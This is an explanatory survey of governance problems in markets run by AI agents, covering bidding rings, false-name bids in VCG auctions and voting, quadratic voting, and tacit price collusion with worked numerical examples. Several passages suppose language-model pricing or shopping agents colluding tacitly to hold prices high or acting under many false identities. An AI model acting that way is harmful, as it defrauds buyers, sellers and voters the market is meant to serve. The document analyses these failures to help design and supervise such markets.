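# Governance Problems in AI Agent Markets: Collusion, False Identities, Reputation Manipulation and Regulatory Capture

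## Markets and institutions run by AI agents, and four ways they fail

In an agent market, software acts for at least one side of the trade by searching, haggling, bidding, paying or setting the price. Much of the newer software consists of language-model agents. A language-model agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that somebody has given a goal and some tools, and that takes actions such as posting a price or buying a laptop with little human input at each step. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal. Principals include a shopper who tells ChatGPT to find a television, a retailer whose software reprices that television every hour, and a developer who hires out a translation agent to other people's agents.

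The clearest small example of such a market is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of the company's employees let copies of its model Claude trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget, and the agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one deal, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one they already had. The pilot shows that a market with agents on both sides can run, but it gives little evidence of how one would run among strangers, because the participants were volunteers from the company that makes the model.

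Shopping agents are still rare in ordinary commerce. The consultancy Bain, cited in iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026), puts them at 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) puts them at under 1% of transactions over the long Black Friday weekend. Agents' purchases through Link, the digital wallet of the payment company Stripe, did set a record on Black Friday, 27 November 2026. iProUP reports that spending was 95% above the previous Friday and that one buyer in three had never bought through an agent before, but Stripe gave no dollar amounts. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or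 suggestion.

### The layers of an agent market

Two agents that have never dealt with each other need ways to exchange messages, use outside tools, identify each other and pay. Open standards now exist for each of these.

Agents use A2A (Agent2Agent) to ask one another for work and coordinate tasks. The Linux Foundation released version 1.0 in March 2026 (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, to connect to tools. With a common standard, each agent and each service needs to implement only that standard, and agents don't need a separate connection to every database or service (Aldridge, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, 2026).

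Registries handle the identities of agents. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain that has been live since January 2026, provides three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a file describing it, the reputation registry records feedback from clients, and the validation registry records independent checks of the agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the standard stores the feedback but leaves readers to score it themselves.

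Programs can pay each other using x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. An agent, which needs no account, requests a paid resource from a web server. The server replies with its payment terms and the long-unused web status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin (a digital token whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar) and repeats the request with the payment attached. An intermediary verifies and settles the payment, and the server sends the resource. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) distinguishes x402, which helps an agent pay, from a registry, which helps the other side decide whether to trust that agent.

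Retail has mostly kept to bank cards. *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI opened to a limited group of American subscribers on 13 November 2026. It pays with a substitute card number, and the user approves each purchase, for example by fingerprint. According to the same source, Walmart plans to give each agent a separate profile on a customer's account, with optional spending limits, to offer developers an MCP gateway, and to block agents that break its rules. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) notes that Amazon has shut out Meta's shopping agent. So in these shops a single company writes the rules and decides which agents may enter. Much of the trade may also bypass the new standards. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the vendor's own network of merchants, reports that only 20% of agents' orders in the week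 of Black Friday went through a commerce protocol. Most of the others presumably went through checkout pages built for people.

Aldridge finds that the open standards let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and show who it is, but do not determine who gets the resource when many agents compete for it. Aldridge has a commercial tie to a company that develops one of the trading designs in the survey, and so has some stake in this finding. The finding still holds up, because x402 carries a price that the seller has already set and ERC-8004 carries records, while allocation needs a different kind of rule.

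### Four families of rules

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or bids into an outcome and payments. It is incentive-compatible if no participant gains by misreporting what it wants or knows. The designer can then let participants pursue their own interests and still learn the information needed for the collective decision.

Auctions use buyers' wish for a bargain to reveal who values a thing most. Suppose three agents bid for an hour of computing time that is worth $10, $8 and $5 to their principals. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is $8 if all three bid honestly. The winner's own bid doesn't affect the price. If the first agent bid $9 instead of $10, it would save nothing, and if it bid $7, it would lose an hour worth $10 that it could have bought for $8. Each agent therefore does best by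 bidding what the hour is worth to its principal, and the hour goes to the principal who values it most.

Voting rules turn voters' efforts to get their own way into a group decision. When voters simply want different things, voting is meant to produce an outcome that reflects the group's preferences, provided that ballots are sincere and properly weighted. Some questions have a right answer, such as when a panel of agents votes on whether a piece of work meets its specification. Combining many judgements is then meant to produce fewer errors than relying on one.

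A reputation system collects reports on past conduct and shows a score to future partners. It relies on sellers wanting future business, since a seller who cheats gains once and then loses customers for as long as the record lasts. Records sustain cooperation even among parties who may never meet again, because others can see bad behaviour and punish it. Hadfield and Koh (2025) trace this insight to game theory in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter on the economics of AI agent markets.

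Delegation protocols are rules by which one agent hands a task and some authority to another and checks the result. They rely on the worker's wish to be paid. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, follow a delegated task through six stages. A requester finds a provider, perhaps in a registry, agrees on the specification and price, and locks the money in escrow, where neither side can touch it. The provider does the work. An evaluator compares the work with the specification, the escrow pays out on approval, and a dispute procedure handles any remaining disagreement. Each step can work correctly and the result can still be wrong, because the escrow pays on approval whether or not the work is good, so much depends on the evaluator. Of the 12 systems and standards that Sun and colleagues compared, none fully guaranteed that bad work would fail the check. Seven offered a partial or conditional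 guarantee, and some of the other five, including x402, only handle payment.

### Four failures

Collusion means that rivals restrain competition with each other. In a bidding ring, for example, antique dealers agree before a sale that only one of them will bid on a clock, and afterwards they share the saving. In the auction above, if the $8 bidder stays away by arrangement, the winner pays $5 and the two have $3 to divide at the seller's expense. Collusion is explicit when rivals agree to it. It is tacit when each holds back without an agreement because it expects the others to answer a price cut, as two petrol stations on the same corner might. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes collusion from miscoordination and conflict, in which agents fail to cooperate, because colluding agents do cooperate, in a setting where the rest of society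 needs them to compete.

In a Sybil attack, one party acts under many identities to gain influence meant for many parties. Ballot stuffing is a familiar example. Someone who votes in the names of forty absent neighbours adds forty votes to the count without persuading anyone. The attack works against any rule that counts each identity as a separate party, so it threatens review scores and panels of evaluators as much as elections.

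Reputation manipulation makes a record misrepresent past conduct. A restaurant owner might pay for fifty glowing reviews from people who never ate there. A builder with many angry customers might close the firm and open another under a new name, which is called whitewashing. Whitewashing takes only one new identity at a time, while buying reviews requires accomplices or false identities.

The last failure is regulatory capture, in which a supervisor or rule-maker comes to serve those it oversees instead of those it acts for. A supervisor is any party, human or software, whose job is to observe others and report to the principal or the public. For example, a building inspector might pass faulty wiring because the construction firm has hinted at a well-paid job next year. No bribe is needed, and the inspector may sincerely come to see things the firm's way. Sun and colleagues use a narrower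 definition suited to software, in which a coalition gains lasting control over rules or the settlement of disputes. Their definition would cover an outright takeover of the inspectorate but could miss an inspector influenced by the hope of a job.

### What changes when the participants are software

These failures are much older than computers, and AI agents won't necessarily make them worse, but there are four reasons to expect at least some change.

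Copying an AI agent costs almost nothing, and in some markets so does giving it a new identity. Hammond and colleagues call easy duplication a fundamental fact about AI systems. A developer pays once to train a model and can then run millions of instances. Hadfield and Koh point out that human identity is a legal construction that states built up over centuries through surnames, citizenship rolls and birth registers, and that agents have no equivalent yet. An agent that pays over x402 needs only a cryptographic key, and its owner can generate another thousand in a moment, whereas an agent that pays through ChatGPT Wallet needs an adult subscriber with an American bank card. False identities will probably become widespread in the first kind of market well before they cause problems in the second.

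Many agents also share one underlying model, and so may share its mistakes. A good market can tolerate foolish traders if their errors are independent and cancel out. In a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder, which Aldridge recounts, simulated traders who bid at random, barred only from trading at a loss, came close to the efficiency of human traders. But ten shopping agents that run on the same model and overrate the same brand all push its price up, and five evaluators with the same blind spot work more like one evaluator. On collusion, Hadfield and Koh raise the similar possibility that a single supplier could sell competing firms agents that happen to be good at keeping prices up.

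Software also reacts quickly. If a rival's program can match a price cut within seconds, the cut wins few customers, so sellers have less reason to undercut each other. This speed can also make software hard to supervise. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes, according to Hadfield and Koh, and automated trading probably made the fall worse. Aldridge notes that high-frequency traders amplified the crash but did not trigger it, so the episode is better evidence of how trouble spreads than of how it starts.

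Finally, an operator can replace the model behind an agent overnight while keeping the agent's name and every favourable review. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* therefore recommends that an identity go beyond a name or wallet address and tie together the operator, the model or software version, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. Anthropic's office market gives some idea of what a hidden change can do. In two of its four parallel runs, a random half of the participants got a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller took in $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Those runs were simulations in which no goods changed hands, and people might examine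 a deal more closely if it cost them real money.

Other properties of software could make these markets easier to govern. A supervisory program could check every transaction, where a human inspector samples a few. Hadfield and Koh also discuss how agents that can read each other's source code could, in principle, make commitments that people cannot, though this would presumably help a cartel as much as an honest partnership. Whether these advantages outweigh the problems is an empirical question, and Hadfield and Koh warn that there is too little evidence on how even current models behave and that findings about one generation may not hold for the next.

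### The kinds of evidence

A theorem holds in every case that meets its assumptions. The proof that honest bidding is the best strategy in a second-price auction covers any bidder who acts alone and under one name, and no number of experiments could establish this so generally. Controlled experiments can show whether a particular language-model agent bids honestly. The experimenter changes one thing, such as the model behind an agent, and keeps the rest fixed, so that any difference in results can be attributed to that change. The results hold for the prompts, number of rivals and stakes that the experimenter chose, and applying them to a live market takes further argument.

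Measurements of live systems show what happens outside controlled experiments, and how often. Public blockchains suit this work because anyone can count the registrations and payments recorded on them. But the records identify only addresses, and one firm may control a hundred of them. Motive is even harder to infer from this data than ownership. Court and case records are better evidence of motive, since litigation can bring out emails, contracts and testimony that companies never meant to publish. However, they cover only conduct that somebody noticed and thought worth pursuing, and a settlement usually leaves the disputed facts undecided.

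Regulatory capture often leaves no suspicious price or payment, so research on it relies on interviews. People who have worked in or alongside a regulator can describe how influence operates day to day. Their accounts show what insiders perceived, but few people describe themselves as captured, so researchers need to check the accounts against any available documents.

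## Auctions and votes in theory: coalitions and false identities

Honest bidding was best for the $10 bidder in the computing-time auction, and the same holds for any bidder acting alone in a second-price auction of one item. The bidder wants to win if the highest other bid is below its own value and to lose if that bid is above it. Bidding exactly its value achieves both, so no other bid ever does better, and the bidder doesn't need to guess the highest other bid. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if honest reporting is best whatever the others report, which is a strong form of incentive compatibility. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) explains that honest bidding is best because the winner automatically pays the smallest amount it could have bid and still won.

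In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so bidders can gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them. The item can then go to someone who values it less than a losing bidder does. In Conitzer and Yokoo's example, a bidder who values the item at $100 bids $70, hoping for a bargain, and loses to a rival who values it at $90 but bids $80.

### Bidding rings

Suppose three bidders value an item at $100, $80 and $60. If they all bid honestly, the price is $80. If the top two form a ring and the second stays away, the price falls to $60 and the ring has $20 to share.

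The proof above still holds, but it only covers a change in one bid while the others stay fixed. The $100 bidder can't lower the price alone, because the price depends on other people's bids. The $80 bidder can lower it but gains nothing by doing so. If the $100 bidder pays the $80 bidder to bid less, both can gain, so a rule that is safe against any single bidder lying may not be safe when two bidders cooperate.

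*Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) shows how such a ring can run. The ring gains only if it contains the two bidders with the highest values. A ring of the $100 and $60 bidders would save nothing, since the $80 bidder would still set the price. Bidders don't know one another's values in advance, so each new member makes it more likely that the ring holds the top two. In the model, each member's expected gain rises with the size of the ring, and the best ring includes everyone. The seller's best response is to set a higher reserve price (the minimum at which it will sell), and to raise it further for larger rings.

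A ring also has to find out which member values the item most, and members may lie about this. In Graham and Marshall's solution, the ring first holds its own second-price auction. An outside banker pays each member a fixed sum, and the members submit sealed reports of their values. The member with the highest report goes to the main auction and the others stay out. If that member wins, it pays the seller the second-highest bid in the main auction, and pays the banker whatever is needed to bring the total up to the second-highest report within the ring. In the example, the $100 bidder pays the seller $60 and the banker $20. The total is $80, as in an honest auction, so the bidder has no more reason to lie to the ring than it had to lie to the seller. The banker sets the fixed payments to break even on average.

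Members have little reason to cheat at the main auction either. The ring's bidder still bids $100, so the $80 member could win only by paying more than the item is worth to them. A first-price auction is harder to rig this way, because the ring's bidder has to cut its bid to just over $60 to benefit, and the $80 member could then win by bidding a few dollars more. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) shows that a ring that can't control its members' bids can end all competition among them at a second-price auction, but not at a first-price one. So a seller who picks the second-price format because it gives lone bidders no reason to lie also makes it easier for rings to hold together.

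How much a ring can gain depends on whether its members can pay each other. McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding Rings*, compare a weak cartel, which can't make side payments, with a strong one, which can make them and also shut out newcomers. The weak cartel's best strategy is for all its members to submit identical bids, while the strong one in effect auctions the item again among its members. Suppose all three bidders from the example join and the reserve price is $10. If they all bid $10 and the seller picks a winner at random, the item is worth $80 to the winner on average, and the ring expects to gain $70. With side payments, they can ensure the $100 bidder gets the item, and the gain is $90. Identical bids are also more likely to make a seller suspicious.

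Graham and Marshall based their model on interviews with ring members and auctioneers. One retired auctioneer told them that in 40 years he had never attended an auction without a ring, though this is only an anecdote. The interviews also suggest that rings need little organisation. For example, strangers at a local estate sale may find out in casual conversation that they want different things and agree not to bid against each other.

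### The VCG auction and false names

A bidding ring needs several bidders, but one bidder can act as a whole ring by inventing identities. This doesn't help in a second-price auction of one item, because an extra bid can only raise the price or leave it unchanged. False identities become profitable when a seller offers several goods at once and some bidders want them as a package.

The standard design for such sales is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. Each bidder states a value for every bundle of goods it might want, and the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner pays the loss it causes the others, which is the highest total value they could have had without that winner minus the value they actually get. With one item for sale, VCG is the second-price auction. VCG is strategy-proof as long as each bidder uses one name.

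Suppose that a package bidder offers $100 for goods A and B together and nothing for either alone. A rival values each good at $60, and so both at $120. Under one name, the rival wins both goods and pays $100, the value the package bidder would have received without it. Now suppose that the rival enters under two names, bidding $60 for A under one and $60 for B under the other. Both bids win. Without the first identity, the others could have had at most $100 of value, and with it they have $60 (the second identity's value for B), so the first identity pays the $40 difference. The second also pays $40, and the rival gets both goods for $80 instead of $100.

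In this case only the seller loses, since the goods still go to the bidder who values them most. But suppose the rival values each good at only $30. If the rival bids honestly, the package bidder wins. If the rival bids $100 for A under one name and $100 for B under another, both names win. Without the first name, the other bidders could get goods worth $100 by their bids, and with it they still do, because the second name bid $100 for B. The first name therefore pays nothing, and neither does the second. Goods worth $100 to one bidder go to another who values them at $60, and the seller gets no money.

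This attack is risky for a bidder who doesn't know who else is bidding. If a third party had bid $90 for A alone, the first false identity would have displaced that bid and owed $90, which is more than both goods are worth to the attacker. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) therefore analyses bidders who know only how likely various rival values are. It also cites an earlier result for bidders who do know one another's values. Under some assumptions, if no bidder can gain by changing only their own bid, VCG still guarantees a reasonable share of the possible value. So false names may do less damage in typical auctions than in the worst case.

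An attacker can also reduce the risk by abandoning an identity after the auction. In another of Conitzer and Yokoo's examples, one bidder offers $100 for A and B together, a second offers $40 for A, and a third wants only B, which it values at $20. The third bids $100 for A under one name and $60 for B under another. It wins both items, owing $40 under the first name and nothing under the second. It then abandons the first name without paying and keeps B for free. Requiring each identity to deposit its full bid in advance would presumably stop this version, though not the earlier ones.

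#### Why no efficient auction is safe

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, prove that a better payment rule can't fix this problem. An auction is false-name-proof if bidding honestly under a single name is always a bidder's best strategy, and they show that no such auction of several goods can always give the goods to the bidders who together value them most.

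Their proof can be followed with the numbers above. Suppose that an auction had both properties.

1. The package bidder offers $100 for the pair, one small bidder values only A, at $60, and another values only B, at $60. The small bidders must win, because $120 exceeds $100. The A bidder can't pay more than $41. If A were worth only $41 to it, it would still have to win, and at no more than $41, so a $60 bidder facing a higher price would simply claim to be a $41 bidder. The same goes for the B bidder.
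2. Replace the two small bidders with one who values each good at $60. This bidder must win both, and must pay no more than $82, since otherwise it would enter as the two small bidders.
3. Now let this bidder value each good at $45, or $90 for the pair. The package bidder should win. But if the other bidder claims $60 for each good, it gets both for at most $82 and comes out at least $8 ahead.

Honest bidding is therefore not best in the third case, which contradicts the assumption. The argument doesn't depend on a particular payment formula, so it rules out every auction of this kind.

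VCG is safe from false names in some markets, though. Yokoo and colleagues show that bidders can't gain from false names if they all treat the goods as substitutes, meaning that a rise in one good's price never makes a bidder give up another good whose price has stayed the same. Interchangeable hours of computing time would qualify if each extra hour is worth no more to a bidder than the one before, but a flight and a hotel room for the same trip would not. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives a different condition, which depends only on the other bidders. A bidder can't gain from false names if an additional good adds less to the others' combined value the more goods they already have. This must hold for the others as a group, not just for each of them separately. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that conditions like these are of limited use, because sellers often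 hold package auctions precisely when goods are worth more together.

An auction that is safe from false names can also be vulnerable to rings. Yokoo and colleagues describe two bidders in a VCG auction where false names are useless. The first values A at 10, B at 9 and both at 18, and the second values A at 9, B at 10 and both at 18. If they are honest, each wins its favourite good, pays 8 and gains 2. If each pretends to want only its favourite, neither displaces anyone, so both pay nothing and each gains 10. Conversely, if a seller fixes a price and draws the winner at random from everyone willing to pay it, groups gain nothing by lying, but a bidder with fifty names has fifty chances to win. An operator therefore has to check for the two problems separately.

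#### What false-name-proof auctions give up

The simplest false-name-proof auction sells everything as a single bundle at the second-highest bid for the whole. A bidder gains nothing by splitting a bid across several names, because only one name can win. However, the goods can't go to different people. If the package bidder values the bundle at $100 and the two small bidders value their items at $60 each, the package bidder wins, and the sale creates $100 of value instead of the possible $120.

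The Minimal Bundle auction, described by Conitzer and Yokoo, does better. It gives the highest bidder only the goods that bidder wants, then moves to the next-highest bidder whose goods are still available. Each winner pays the highest rival bid that includes any of the same goods. Suppose bidders offer $100 for A and B, $80 for C and D, $70 for B and D, $60 for C alone and $50 for A alone. The first two win and pay $70 each. If the first bidder split its bid, it would pay $50 for A and $70 for B, a total of $120. But when the package bidder faces two small bidders, this auction gives the same wrong result as the single-bundle sale. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposed another design, which beat the single-bundle sale in simulations but also can't guarantee the best allocation.

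*VCG Under False-name Attacks* cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, any false-name-proof auction of m goods achieves at most 2/(m+1) of the possible value in its worst case. This limit is two thirds for two goods and a tenth for nineteen. Conitzer and Yokoo note that the worst case may seldom occur in practice, so an operator might sensibly accept some false names in exchange for better allocations.

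### Voting

Voting rules are easier to manipulate because they usually have no payments to keep people honest. The central result is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Wagman and Conitzer (2008) state in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*. It applies to rules that involve no chance and choose among at least three alternatives, where voters may rank the alternatives in any order and each alternative wins under some set of votes. Any such rule is either a dictatorship, in which only one voter's preferences count, or sometimes rewards a voter for lying.

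Suppose nine agents choose a supplier by plurality vote, with ties broken alphabetically. Four prefer Acme and four prefer Brown. The ninth likes Clark best, then Brown, then Acme. If the ninth votes honestly, Acme and Brown tie and Acme wins. If it votes for Brown, Brown wins by five to four, which the ninth agent prefers. The theorem shows that every non-dictatorial rule meeting its conditions has a case like this. It doesn't show how often such cases come up, or whether a voter would recognise one.

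If the conditions are relaxed, some voting rules give voters no reason to misreport their preferences. Majority voting between two alternatives is strategy-proof. So is taking the median vote when voters choose a number, such as a spending limit, and each prefers outcomes closer to their own favourite.

A voter can manipulate either rule by using false names. If three voters want spending limits of $10, $20 and $30, the median is $20. If the third voter adds two identities that also vote for $30, the median becomes $30. Under majority voting, one supporter of A who faces two supporters of B needs two extra names to win.

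*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2008) characterizes all the voting rules that treat alternatives alike, never punish anyone for taking part and never reward anyone for voting more than once. With two alternatives, the most responsive such rule chooses an alternative if every vote is for it and otherwise flips a fair coin. B therefore wins half the time even if 100 voters prefer A and only one prefers B.

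If A and B have one vote each, a rule that treats them alike must give each a one-half chance of winning. Suppose a second vote for A arrives. If it raised A's chance, the first A voter would have had a reason to cast it under a false name. If it lowered A's chance, an honest second supporter would have done better not to vote. A's chance therefore stays at one half, and the same argument applies to each further vote for A. The rule can't respond to additional supporters because it can't distinguish them from false names.

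With more than two alternatives, the best rule draws two of them at random and applies the unanimity rule to that pair. Even if every voter ranks A first, A wins only if it is drawn, which happens two times in three with three alternatives and one time in five with ten.

#### When names cost something

These results assume that extra identities are free. Wagman and Conitzer suppose instead that each extra vote costs c, and that a voter values a win for their favourite at 1. The best rule for two alternatives then picks the leader with probability one half, plus c for each vote of its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so an extra vote never gains a voter more than it costs. As the number of voters grows, close results become rare, and the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

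However, groups can share the cost. Suppose c is 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each. If each A supporter casts one extra vote, A's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so each supporter gains 0.3 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also derive the best rule that resists such groups, and under it votes affect the outcome much less. The table gives A's chance of winning when B has one vote and c is 0.15.

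| Votes for A | Majority rule | Free names | Costly names, lone cheats | Costly names, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8125 |

The group-proof rule doesn't get much better in large electorates. If c is 0.1 and each voter's chance of preferring A is between one third and two thirds, the minority's choice still wins at least 40% of the time as the electorate grows. Even the rule that guards only against lone cheats depends on names being reasonably expensive. If an outcome is worth $10 to each voter and a new name costs one cent, c is 0.001, and A needs a lead of 500 votes to be sure of winning.

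An operator can instead check the identities of only some voters. In Conitzer and Yokoo's scheme, if A leads by 60 votes to 40, the operator asks 41 of A's voters to identify themselves. If 41 different people respond, A wins. If some don't respond, the operator removes their votes and starts again. Nobody gains from casting extra votes, because the winning side must always show more real people than the other side has votes. The scheme still needs something outside the vote that a voter can't duplicate, such as an identity document.

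#### Quadratic voting

Majority voting doesn't measure how much each voter cares. Quadratic voting is meant to fix this by letting people buy votes with credits, at a cost equal to the square of the number they buy. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The tenth vote alone costs 19 credits, so only someone who cares a great deal will buy it.

The rising price works only if the operator knows which votes belong to the same person. Ten votes cost 100 credits under one identity, but a voter with ten identities can buy one vote under each and pay 10 credits in total. The problem is worse if the operator gives every identity its own allowance of 100 credits, because ten identities can then cast 100 votes where one could cast ten. Nine friends who don't care about the result work as well as nine false identities, since each can cast a vote on the voter's behalf.

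Charging for identities is of limited help. If each extra identity costs 5 credits, a voter who wants ten votes can cast two under each of five identities. This costs 20 credits for the votes and 20 for the extra identities, a total of 40, compared with 100 for ten votes under one identity. To stop this voter from splitting at all, the fee would have to be 50 credits, because casting five votes under each of two identities already saves that much. For a voter who wants twenty votes, the fee would have to be 200. The required fee rises with the square of the number of votes, so a fee low enough for ordinary participants won't deter the voters with the most at stake.

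### What the theorems assume

In the auction models, bidders know what the goods are worth to them. In an agent market, the principal has the preferences and the agent reports them, often after a short interview or a few lines of instruction. A strategy-proof rule removes the agent's reason to lie, but it can't correct the agent's misunderstanding of what the principal wants. In Anthropic's office market, an agent bought its owner a snowboard the owner already had, and a strategy-proof auction would not have prevented that mistake.

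The classic results also assume a fixed set of participants, each with one name. The work on false names drops this assumption but still distinguishes one party with many names from many separate parties. Agent markets may blur this distinction. If one company's model bids for ten different shoppers, all ten principals are real and no identity is false, yet one system sets all ten bids. A ring of human bidders has to find its members, learn their values and share the gains, while a common supplier may already have solved the first two problems. Whether such a supplier counts as one bidder or ten is partly for the market's rule-makers to decide.

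Finally, the guarantee of honest bidding holds only if the operator is honest. In a sealed second-price auction with bids of $100 and $80, an operator who sees both can invent a third bid of $99 and collect $19 more. Graham and Marshall report that auctioneers facing rings do invent bids, which the trade calls "lift-lining". An online shop that runs the auction, holds the bids and sells its own goods has the means and a motive to do the same. Bidders who suspect this have a reason to bid below their values.

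Publishing every bid, as an auction on a public blockchain might, would let outsiders check the price and so keep the operator honest. But Graham and Marshall point out that if the auctioneer announces who bid what, a ring can use the information to reward loyal members and penalise cheats. Publishing bids could therefore help a ring enforce its agreement, particularly if the same bidders meet repeatedly.

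## Repeated dealing in theory: tacit collusion and reputation

Sellers who compete every day can collude without an agreement or the side payments used in a bidding ring, because each can answer a price cut today with a lower price tomorrow. This tacit collusion harms buyers, but repeated dealing also supports reputation, which protects them. In both cases, a seller weighs an immediate gain against later losses.

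### When a high price can last

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers each offer one product that costs $1 to supply, and all set their prices simultaneously in every period. At the Nash price of $1.33, no seller gains by changing its own price alone, and each earns $0.08 per potential customer. The monopoly price of $2.05 maximises the sellers' joint profit and earns each of them $0.20. If one seller cuts its price to $1.50 while the other three stay at $2.05, it earns $0.34 and each rival's profit falls to $0.08.

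In a single period, a seller profits by cutting its price. But suppose all four sellers charge $2.05 as long as everyone else has done so, and charge $1.33 forever once anyone has charged less. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy. A seller that cuts its price gains $0.14 once and then loses $0.12 in every later period.

How much those later losses matter to the seller depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar of profit one period from now. It is below 1 because money now is worth more than money later, and because the market may not last. Let C be the profit from colluding, D the profit from cutting the price (the deviation profit) and N the profit at the Nash price.

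1. A seller that keeps to the high price earns C in every period, which is worth C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ) today.
2. A seller that cuts earns D now and N in every later period, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ).
3. Keeping to the high price is at least as good if C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ), or, after multiplying by 1 − δ, if C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN.
4. Solving for δ gives δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

In Lee's market, the threshold for a cut to $1.50 is 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54. The four sellers can hold the monopoly price against that cut if each values a dollar of next period's profit at 54 cents or more today. The most profitable cut is to about $1.60, which earns $0.355 by the market's demand formula and raises the threshold to about 0.56.

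Most firms are far more patient than this. The relevant period is the time rivals need to respond. If they respond within a day, a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year has a discount factor of about 0.9997. The factor would fall below 0.54 only if rivals took more than six years to respond. Among sellers with fast pricing software, impatience alone will rarely prevent collusion.

However, sellers may never reach a high price, even when the condition for sustaining one holds. Charging $1.33 in every period is also stable, however patient the sellers are. Sellers who can't talk have to settle on the same high price and guess how the others would respond to a cut. Lee points out that both tasks are easier when rivals use the same decision rule, which is a reason to watch markets where many sellers use the same model. A high price also lasts only if sellers don't know when the market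 will end. In a known last period, they have no future profits to lose by cutting, so they all cut. Sellers then have no reason to hold the price up in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

### What makes collusion harder

With more sellers, a cheat can take customers from more rivals. In a two-seller version of Lee's market, the most profitable price cut raises the cheat's profit by about a fifth, and the threshold is about 0.39. With four sellers, the figures are about three quarters and 0.56. Lee cites George Stigler's 1964 theory of oligopoly for the prediction that collusion is harder among many firms. The theory also stressed the difficulty of detecting cheating. Sellers often can't see what their rivals charge, so they must infer a secret discount from the customers they lose.

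Unequal patience also makes collusion harder, because each seller has to meet the threshold separately. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this for two sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. If one seller has a discount factor of 0.95 and the other 0.3, the impatient one will cut its price, and the patient one then has no reason to keep its own price high. In their model, the threshold rises with the price the sellers aim for, so two sellers who can't sustain the monopoly price might still sustain a lower one. A seller that cares only about the current period will always cut its price. A principal can partly set a language-model agent's patience by telling it to maximise either this week's profit or long-run profit.

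Poor monitoring raises the threshold because a seller that cheats may escape punishment. If rivals notice a cut with probability ρ, Keppo and colleagues show that the threshold becomes (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)). With the figures from Lee's market, it is 0.54 if rivals always notice, 0.70 if they notice half the time and 0.92 if they notice one cut in ten. A seller's temptation to cheat depends on how well its rivals can observe the market, not on how well it can observe the market itself.

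Keppo and colleagues assume that sellers never wrongly suspect a rival of cutting its price. Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model does not make this assumption. Firms in the model see only the market price, which falls both when a rival cheats and when demand is weak, so they can't tell which has happened. If they punished forever, the first slump in demand would end collusion permanently. They therefore punish for a limited time and then return to colluding. Price wars break out even though nobody has cheated, but firms can't ignore low prices, because cheating would then be profitable.

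Online shops that post their prices come close to perfect monitoring, since a program can check every rival's prices every minute. Private discounts and individually negotiated deals make monitoring much harder.

### Punishment as the mark of collusion

Suppose four sellers charge $2.05 and none would react to a rival's price cut. Each could raise its profit by three quarters by charging $1.60, but hasn't discovered this. Lee cites several studies in which pricing algorithms produced apparently collusive prices because they had explored too little. Such prices are fragile because one seller with better software could bring them down. Colluding sellers charge the same $2.05, but each would lose by cutting its price because the others would respond.

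To tell the two situations apart, a researcher can force one seller to cut its price for a period and watch the others. If they cut their prices too, and prices later climb back, they are punishing the first seller's cut and then resuming cooperation. Lee calls this pattern the signature of tacit collusion. High prices can occur without this pattern. In Lee's mixed markets, the model that anchored the high price responded to a new price cut only about one time in five.

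Many of these studies report a collusion index, (average profit − N)/(C − N), with C taken at the monopoly price. The index is 0 at the Nash level and 1 at the monopoly level. It measures how much the sellers earn but doesn't show what would happen to a seller that cut its price.

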